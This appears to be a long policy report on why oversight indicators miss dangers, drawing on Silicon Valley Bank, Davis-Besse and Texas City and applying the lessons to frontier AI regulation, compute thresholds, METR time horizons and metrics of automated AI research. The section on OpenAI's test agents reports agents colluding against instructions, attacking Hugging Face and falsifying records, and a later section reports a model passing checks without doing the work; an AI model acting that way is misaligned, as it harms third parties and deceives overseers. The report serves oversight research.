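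The EU has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025 but has delayed the rules for trading risks. The EU's output floor started at 50% and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The UK's rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and its floor is also due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The example bank would report a capital ratio of 21.4% under the EU's 2026 floor of 55%, but 10% under the existing American rules, which give mortgages a 50% weight.

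## Dangerous states that the indicators did not show

If interest rates rose by two percentage points, losses on government bonds could wipe out the example bank's capital. Another bank might have the same assets and debts, except that its bonds mature within a year and would lose very little value. Both banks report a capital ratio of 11.8% and a leverage ratio of 4%, so a supervisor who looks only at those figures can't tell which one is in danger.

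### When two states look the same

A dangerous state is a blind spot if some safe state gives the overseer exactly the same readings on every indicator. Any rule based only on those readings, from a single threshold to a complicated formula, gives the same answer for both states. A stricter threshold can catch the dangerous state only by flagging the safe one too, and measuring the same quantities more precisely doesn't help.

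Most readings are noisy, so in practice the overseer compares probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after a reading = odds before × P(reading | dangerous) / P(reading | safe)

In a complete blind spot, each possible reading is as likely in the dangerous state as in the safe one, so the odds of danger never change, however many readings the overseer takes. If a reading is 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous state, it raises a 1% probability of danger to only 1.2%, but 20 independent readings like it would raise the probability to about 28%. To remove a blind spot, the overseer has to measure something that differs between the two states, or disturb the system and see whether they respond differently.

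The table lists five common causes, with examples from the company that the fictional New York official oversees.

| Cause | Dangerous state | Safe state with the same readings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the quantity | The model writes most of its own safety tests | Independent staff write them |
| A scoring rule hides the difference | The model completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in, which counts as a failure | The model completes none |
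| An average conceals it | Safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, but only half of the rare requests about weapons | Safeguards stop 99% in every category |
| It depends on how systems interact | Agents share what they discover | The same agents work separately |
| The reading arrives too late | The company has switched to a stronger model since the report | The company still uses the model it tested |

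Real disasters usually involve more than one of these problems. Overseers also tend to use readings to choose where to look next, so a misleading reading can keep them from finding the evidence that would correct it.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and took their deposits. Its parent company had assets of about $212 billion when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares the company at the end of 2022 with other large American banks, leaving out the very largest:

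| Measure | Silicon Valley Bank | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity as a share of RWA | 12% | 10% |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity bonds as a share of securities | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured deposits as a share of deposits | 94% | 41% |

The bank's capital levels made it look safer than its peers. Credit rating agencies showed no alarm either, and Moody's had last changed the company's rating in 2007.

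The other rows show the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. Under accounting rules, a bank can record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature and is able to. Bonds recorded this way made up about 43% of the company's assets, or roughly $91 billion. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their market value by about 6%, or more than $5 billion, without changing the capital ratio. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had also removed its hedges, which would have paid out when rates rose.

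*Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the bank had also elected to exclude from its capital any unrealised losses on bonds it might sell. Counting these losses would have reduced its capital by $1.9 billion in December 2022, but the report notes that the bank would still have been well capitalised. The March 2026 proposal would end this choice but would still not count losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which were by far the larger part of the portfolio.

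The rule for held-to-maturity bonds has some logic, because a bank that holds them to maturity gets its money back, but whether it can hold them that long depends on its depositors. A bank with the same bonds and loyal, insured depositors might have waited out the losses, so the danger came from the combination of bonds and deposits. Supervisors used a common measure of stable funding, the ratio of core deposits to assets. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and brokered deposits but include large uninsured current accounts. By this measure the bank's funding looked stable, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review.

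Most of those accounts belonged to companies that knew one another or had the same investors. Suppose 1,000 depositors with equal balances each have a 1% chance of leaving on any day. If they decide independently, about ten leave each day, and it is very rare for more than thirty to leave. If they all follow the same rumour, nobody leaves on 99 days out of 100, and everybody leaves on the other day. The average outflow is the same in both cases, but the bank whose depositors follow the rumour will probably look calmer until the day it fails.

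On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, together about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. No quarterly figure could have shown withdrawals this fast in time, although the unrealised losses behind them were public. Some investors had noticed those losses, and bets against the company's shares had been increasing since April 2022. But on 1 March 2023, only one of the 24 analysts covering the shares recommended selling.

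### Davis-Besse, 2002

On 7 March 2002, during a shutdown for inspection and refuelling, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid, which was made of six-inch-thick carbon steel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that boric acid in the reactor's cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through the steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was left. It was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

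The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had introduced a new oversight process two years earlier. It grades inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious (Nuclear Engineering International). During the years when the lid was probably corroding, the NRC consistently rated the plant's operator a good performer. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that on one day in April 2002 the NRC both announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

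The main cause was that no indicator tracked the condition of the lid, and inspecting it thoroughly required a shutdown. Acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid were indirect signs. NRC inspectors knew of both, but they didn't realise what these could mean and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. The operator also misidentified the source of the deposits.

The good rating then kept the danger hidden for longer, because the NRC inspected highly rated plants less and asked them fewer questions. Suppose each inspection has a 10% chance of finding a hidden fault. With four inspections a year, finding it takes 2.5 years on average. If a good rating cuts inspections to two a year, finding it takes five years on average, and the fault grows in the meantime.

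The same process worked at the Palo Verde plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the NRC raised concerns there early and kept raising them until the owner reversed a decline in safety. The NRC's measurements showed that decline, but they did not show the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, the liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of them were in or near work trailers close to the stack.

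The chairman of the Chemical Safety Board said in a speech that BP often assessed risks at its refineries, but mainly risks to personal safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and burns, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control. Process safety failures are rare but can kill many people at once.

Injury rates are a good indicator of everyday hazards such as falls, but a very poor one of the risk of a major explosion. Suppose a refinery records about 20 injuries a year, and neglected maintenance raises the annual risk of a major explosion from one in 1,000 to one in 50. In 98 years out of 100, there would still be no explosion and about 20 injuries. If managers also ran a successful campaign against falls, the injury rate would improve while the refinery became far more dangerous.

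The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, even though the refinery had a history of fatal accidents, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An investigator said OSHA also seemed to have too few qualified inspectors, so a better indicator alone would not have solved the problem.

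Much other evidence pointed to danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes earlier incidents in which the tower overfilled, a 2002 study that warned of a major accident, and a 2003 audit that found the site's equipment in poor condition. It also lists faulty instruments and a poor control board display, so the people running the unit also couldn't see some of what was happening in it.

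The U.S. Chemical Safety Board told BP to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. Standards for process safety indicators have since appeared across the industry. A refinery could, for instance, count how often a tower fills above its safe limit. Overfilling is much more common than explosions, so the count can change early enough to be useful.

### OpenAI's test agents, 2026

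In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on tests of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

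A score for one agent doesn't measure what a group can do. Suppose an attack requires four discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A single agent would make all four about once in 100 million attempts. Among 700 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about seven in a million. If the 700 share everything they find, the group's chance is over 99%. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the real advantage would be smaller. Even so, two companies could report the same score for a single agent and face very different risks. The test scores might not have revealed the attack either, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores at all.

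Monitoring individual agents is more promising, because agents often wrote about the contact in their reasoning. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgment when it already knew what to look for, and the outside researchers didn't check it. Still, it suggests that an overseer could have discovered the contact by watching agents one at a time. She would have had to test agents together or follow the communication between them to learn how dangerous the group had become.

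A monthly report would also have come too late, even if it had contained the right number. Most of the attack took place over two days, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the breach until a week later.

The numbers in the investigation are estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught these agents making several mistakes and expect that others remain. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, though every case the researchers found was small.

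### Stress tests

A stress test measures how a system responds to a shock. In the notation above, the shock u moves state s to u(s), and the test compares m(u(d)) with m(u(s)). Of the two banks with capital ratios of 11.8%, the one with medium-term bonds loses 4 and has no capital left if interest rates rise by two percentage points. The other loses at most 0.8, which leaves it a capital ratio of about 9.4%. The supervisor can calculate this without changing anything at either bank if she knows when the bonds mature.

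Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022, so the tests revealed a problem that the capital ratio did not show. Managers began arranging more funding but didn't finish, and they switched to less cautious assumptions in the tests. The Federal Reserve was not due to run its first stress test of the company until 2024, because the rules gave growing banks a long time to adjust.

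A stress test covers only the shocks that someone thinks of including. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, its staff analysed rising interest rates and pressure on deposits but did not consider withdrawals as fast as those of March 2023. More realistic tests can expose simpler problems. Silicon Valley Bank did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, and it lacked the necessary arrangements when the run came. A practice loan would have revealed this. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

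Nobody can calculate how a shock would affect an AI system the way a bank supervisor can for a bank, so companies have to run actual tests. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The same model can look dangerous or fairly safe depending on the conditions, so an overseer who sees one figure should ask under which conditions it was measured.

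Tests of this kind also carry risks. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. A supervisor who asks a company to test hundreds of agents together should first ask how it will contain them.

### Inspection and discretion

Inspectors can look for things that nobody chose as an indicator, which is a large part of Wills's argument for supervising AI developers. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of compute, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then watch meetings and learn how the developer was using its own unreleased models. At first they would mostly spread good practices between companies, but in extreme cases they could revoke a licence.

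Access before release seems especially valuable after the July attack. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

Besides the danger of arbitrary or deferential officials, Wills acknowledges that supervision may spread to minor problems and distract from the most serious risks, and that overeager supervisors may block useful products. He thinks careful design and good staff can deal with these problems, but the staff need to be very good. He cites nuclear power as an industry where supervision is well established, yet in 2000 the NRC inspector based at the Davis-Besse plant saw evidence of rust and acid on the vessel head and lacked the expertise to recognise what it meant.

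Wills claims that offering lighter oversight to companies that share information and respond to concerns has the advantage of giving them a reason to cooperate. It may also be a weakness. The NRC's good opinion of Davis-Besse's operator led to fewer inspections while the corrosion grew. A supervisor could reward openness with faster decisions and still inspect every company a minimum number of times, choosing some inspection topics at random.

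### Incident reports

Smaller incidents came before at least three of these four cases. The tower at Texas City had overfilled before, acid had collected at Davis-Besse, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Reports of such events can reveal a danger that no existing indicator covers. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

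But a report is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it. The OpenAI leaders who responded to a service outage in early July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the tests. Agents soon found another way to communicate. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

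Companies may also report less if they expect punishment for what they disclose. Wijk and colleagues say their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected how they drafted their report, although they stand by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem for serious incidents, but it would help less with early signs like those in May, which staff can easily dismiss as minor.

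### When supervisors knew and waited

All these remedies give an overseer more information, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already had a lot of it. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's review and its account of its own internal reports.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank managed liquidity poorly | Issued six findings but kept the rating |
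| June 2022 | The bank had among the highest unrealised losses relative to capital | Put it on a list in an internal report |
| From July 2022 | The bank was failing its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter |
| August 2022 | Its risk management was deficient | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Its interest rate models were unreliable | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
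| 14 February 2023 | Banks with large unrealised losses faced significant risks | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board, with this bank as an example |

The bank failed 24 days after that briefing. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement but never delivered it.

The delay had several causes. The bank had held a good rating when it was smaller, and a new team was reluctant to reverse it quickly. The regional office in San Francisco and staff in Washington had to agree on decisions. Supervisors also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. The review found no unethical behaviour. More evidence usually improves a decision, but the bank may fail while supervisors gather it. If a bank has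 a 2% chance of failing each month, there is a 13% chance that it fails during seven months of preparation.

The NRC also delayed. In 2001 it asked the operator of Davis-Besse to inspect the vessel head by the end of the year, and it drafted an order to shut the plant down. The operator wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and they compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on concern about the operator's costs, and that the chairman strongly disputed this. The NRC (2004) told GAO that its report was unbalanced and rejected two of its recommendations, including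 one to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

These warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Smaller banks ranked above Silicon Valley Bank on the June 2022 list, and a supervisor who acted as forcefully as now seems right would also have acted against banks that survived. Supervisors missed how quickly the depositors could leave, which was important, but they didn't need to know that to act on the stress tests. The shortfall violated a liquidity regulation, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors should have ordered the bank to fix it immediately.

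A rule that required action after a failed liquidity test might have helped. A fixed rule based on capital would not have, because the bank's capital ratio stayed high until the end. OpenAI has adopted a similar requirement to act after its most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but OpenAI can relax the rule if false alarms prove disruptive.

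## Indicators of frontier AI capability and of automated AI research

Few indicators of frontier AI lead to action as directly as OpenAI's most severe alerts, and some lead to none. Training compute has the clearest legal effect, because it determines whether the strictest parts of several laws apply to a developer.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's both set their threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion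 training tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's.

Compute is easy to calculate early, and legislators could also use it to leave small companies alone. It doesn't have to measure danger accurately for that purpose. But missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a much worse mistake than requiring some testing and paperwork for a harmless one above it. Dangerous models are more likely to be missed as training gets more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and in the fourth year it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

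Lowering the threshold by a fixed proportion each year would not reliably solve this, because efficiency gains can depend on scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite a comparison of two neural network designs in which one was 6.3 times as efficient as the other at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gains measured on small training runs may therefore be a poor guide to gains on runs near the legal limits.

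Training compute also stays the same when a developer later gives a model better tools or more time to reason, or sets hundreds of copies to work together. It is the same for one copy working alone as for 700 copies attacking a company. The EU Act makes some allowance for errors like these. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

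Developers above these thresholds must report much more than compute. In the EU they have to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Internal use matters because developers use new models in their own research before anyone outside sees them. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that current mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or doesn't specify which indicators to report. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

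California's approach depends heavily on what companies write in their own frameworks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. They say California still has to make several basic design choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state will need a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

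### Pairing capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds

A developer that has trained a model can test it instead of inferring its abilities from compute. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* connects the test results to safeguards through a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, according to the paper, regulators would set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. American regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

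In a fictional example from the framework, the KRI threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and the paired KCI threshold is security level 3 on a scale of how well a company protects a model against theft. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the developer must meet the KCI threshold to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Suppose that thieves who stole this model would cause that much damage in 20% of cases. The developer can then accept a 5% annual chance of theft, because the annual chance of that damage would be 1% (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). If security level 3 keeps the chance of theft at 4%, it is good enough. If a later model raised the 20% to 50%, the chance of theft would have to fall to 2%, and level 3 would no longer be enough. Under the framework, the developer would then have to pause development until its security improved.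 With a 4% chance of theft, the developer could build models up to the point where thieves would cause that much damage in 25% of cases.

This pair only covers theft. Customers can also misuse a model without stealing it, so the safeguards on ordinary use need their own KCI threshold, and the two risks together must stay within the same 1%. If the developer allows half of that risk for each, the acceptable chance of theft for the first model falls from 5% to 2.5%. The benchmark scores are also uncertain. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a model that solves 23 scores 57.5% and stays below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 71%. The framework recommends tests designed to give an upper bound, with at least as much effort as a real attacker would make. It also acknowledges that developers would struggle to establish such quantitative links with current methods.

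Few companies have tried. For its December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on this scheme. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The results for indicators were particularly weak:

| Criterion | Result among the twelve companies |
|---|---|
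| Numerical KRI thresholds | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Numerical KCI thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers' abilities | Ten scored 10% or less |
| Showing that each pair keeps risk within the tolerance | None scored above 50% |

A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore score much higher by using provisions that already exist, although the same exercise gives only 39% for risk analysis, where the methods are immature. The assessment graded written commitments, so a company with strict internal thresholds that it didn't publish would have scored badly. SaferAI also wrote the grading scheme and had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

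These vague commitments weaken SB 53. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but an official would find it hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to act on "meaningful uplift". SaferAI found phrases of this kind in place of numbers. Clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also let each company judge its safeguards partly by comparison with its competitors. If one competitor lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking any commitment.

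### One number for capability: METR's time horizon

METR summarises a model's capability as its 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can fit a curve to the results to find the time horizon.

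A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour. The choice of percentage matters a great deal, and the right one depends on the hazard. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a very high success rate, whereas a hacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

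Unlike a percentage score, which can't rise above 100%, the time horizon can keep growing as long as testers have harder tasks, so an official can compare models released years apart. By 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

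Suppose only five tasks in the collection take a person longer than 16 hours, and a model completes three of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on long tasks runs from about 23% to 88%, so its horizon could be well below 16 hours or far above it. New long tasks take a lot of work to create, since somebody has to design each one and establish how long a skilled person takes. Until more exist, a supervisor can tell that a strong model has passed 16 hours but not whether its successor is twice as capable or only slightly better.

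Cheating created a further problem. METR obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model attempts 20 ten-hour tasks, completes eight honestly, fails six, and passes the automatic checks on the other six without doing the work. The table uses the curve above with b equal to 1:

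| Treatment of the six cheated tasks | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 6.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 13.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 23.3 hours |

The best way to count cheated tasks depends on the purpose. If the supervisor wants to know how much useful work the model can do, cheated tasks are failures. But a model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheated tasks as failures could underestimate its capability. The supervisor should ask for all three figures and for the rate of cheating, which is evidence about how closely people need to check the model's work.

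### Fourteen measures of automated AI research

Even a precise time horizon would only measure what a model can do on test tasks. It wouldn't show whether researchers at the company barely use the model or hand it most of their work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for *AI research automation*, the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. The metrics are meant to track how far automation has gone, how it affects the pace of AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

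One framework divides oversight into three quantities. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research process needs, *oversight achieved* is how much it gets, and *oversight capacity* is how much the company could provide. The *oversight gap* is demand minus oversight achieved. Suppose AI agents write code changes that need 300 hours of careful review a month. The company's reviewers have 350 hours available but spend only 200 on review because a product launch takes up the rest. Capacity is sufficient, but the gap is 100 hours. If the agents double their output, demand rises to 600 hours, and the company can't close the gap even if its reviewers do nothing else.

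Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for employees. AI tools may make reviewers more effective, and more capable models may make fewer mistakes. Nobody can work out in advance which effects will dominate, so Chan and colleagues want companies to collect data on both sides. The table shows what each metric tracks and how feasible they consider it:

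| Metric | Extent | Progress | Capacity | Achieved | Demand | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tests | ✓ | ✓ | | | | High |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | Moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | | | ✓ | | | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | | | | | ✓ | High |
| 5. Improvements in compute efficiency | ✓ | ✓ | | | | Moderate to high |
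| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | High |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | Low to moderate |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | ✓ | | | ✓ | | Moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI output, by level of oversight | | | | ✓ | ✓ | Low to moderate |
| 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | | | | | ✓ | Low to moderate |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | Moderate to high |
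| 12. Distribution of compute between uses | ✓ | | | | | Moderate to high |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | ✓ | | | | | High |
| 14. Actions that AI has permission to take | ✓ | | | | ✓ | Moderate to high |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **3** | **4** | **6** | |

Ten metrics bear on the extent of automation, but only three on oversight capacity and four on oversight achieved. Of the three for capacity, only the sabotage tests measure it directly; the other two are a survey of opinions and a count of staff. None of the four metrics rated most feasible measures oversight achieved, so a company that began with them could learn a lot about how much work AI was doing but very little about whether anyone was checking it.

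Counting ticks also overstates coverage. Researcher headcount and misalignment tests together tick all five columns, so an official choosing by coverage alone might select only those two, even though headcount is a poor guide to how much research is automated. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still do the tasks that limit overall progress. A company could hire more researchers while AI takes over most of the work, or dismiss researchers because it is short of money.

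Compute's share of research spending is also an ambiguous sign of automation. If a company that spends 80% of its research budget on compute doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to about 89% even if AI does no more of the research. A breakdown of compute by use would help to distinguish automation from larger training runs. Growth in the compute that runs research agents is a sign of automation, especially if it is faster than growth in the compute that serves customers, while growth in training compute may not be.

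This is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading metrics in combination. Their main example pairs AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, with defects in AI output. More AI involvement in such decisions could be harmless if the AI is more reliable than people, and so could more defects if they all occur in minor scripts. A rise in both would be a serious concern, because it suggests that the company is relying on less reliable work where mistakes do the most harm. Even then, this is only suggestive unless the defects affect the kind of output that informs those decisions.

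Defect counts need particular care because they depend on how hard people look. Suppose agents produce 1,000 code changes a month and 100 contain a defect. Careful reviewers catch 80 of the defects and miss 20. If the reviewers start skimming, they might catch only 30 and miss 70. A company that reported only the defects caught in review would then appear to be improving, even though more were getting through. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record what kind of review each output had and whether they found any defect during review, before the output went into use, or afterwards.

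Some of the metrics could also stay nearly flat during a sharp acceleration. If research consisted of tasks done one after another, and AI did its share instantly, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast, since people would still have to do the other tenth. Automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast, so an increase of only five percentage points would double the speed. Real research isn't this simple, and experiments take time and compute, but an official who expects equal changes in automation to have equal effects could badly underestimate an acceleration.

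Chan, Winter and colleagues would add data on whether an acceleration could sustain itself. That depends largely on the returns to research effort, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because better AI researchers then improve AI fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and gradually fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, with no other obstacles, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and companies hold the data that would improve them, particularly data on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

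Most of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators of automation. Companies would collect nearly all of them, so a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations verify the figures or run the surveys themselves. They also recommend confidential reporting to governments on AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending. Companies regard some of this information as highly sensitive. Reporting only industry-wide totals would protect it, but a supervisor couldn't tell from those totals which company needed attention.

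### Monitoring after release

The 2026 report NIST AI 800-4, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers a different stage of a model's life, monitoring after deployment. It sorts this monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Some of Chan and colleagues' metrics fall under these categories. For example, defects in AI output concern functionality, and how researchers divide their time between doing work and checking it concerns human factors.

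NIST's categories include a model's effects on society, which none of the 14 metrics measures. However, they apply too late for some of the dangers in AI research. Monitoring that started at public release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An official could use NIST's six categories for models in internal use, since these are already deployed for her purposes.

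### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. Chan, Winter and colleagues date the start of the rise to March, when the share was 1%. "Leads" is one category on an automation scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. It means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

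Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, which can rate far more work than people could but may share blind spots with the model whose work they rate. Consistent errors would affect the level more than the trend. If the ratings had always been slightly too high, the true share might have risen from almost nothing to 20%, which would still be a huge change in six months. A rise caused by a change in the rating model would be much more misleading, so the company should re-rate a sample of old work whenever it changes that model.

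The share can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose Claude leads one of 100 tasks in February. By August, people still do the other 99, but they have also given Claude 34 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, and hasn't replaced anyone. The true explanation is probably less extreme, but a single share can't distinguish new work from work that AI has taken over. Weighting tasks by how long they would take a person would help, as would reporting the number of tasks alongside the share.

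Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about whether its models could replace researchers, and it used a survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Small surveys can look more reassuring than they are. If none of 20 employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, as many as 14% of all employees could still think so.

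METR's other criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. A survey question about complete replacement would not detect such an acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, repeats the criticism. It also notes that the report's claims apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence was therefore already out of date for Anthropic's most capable system.

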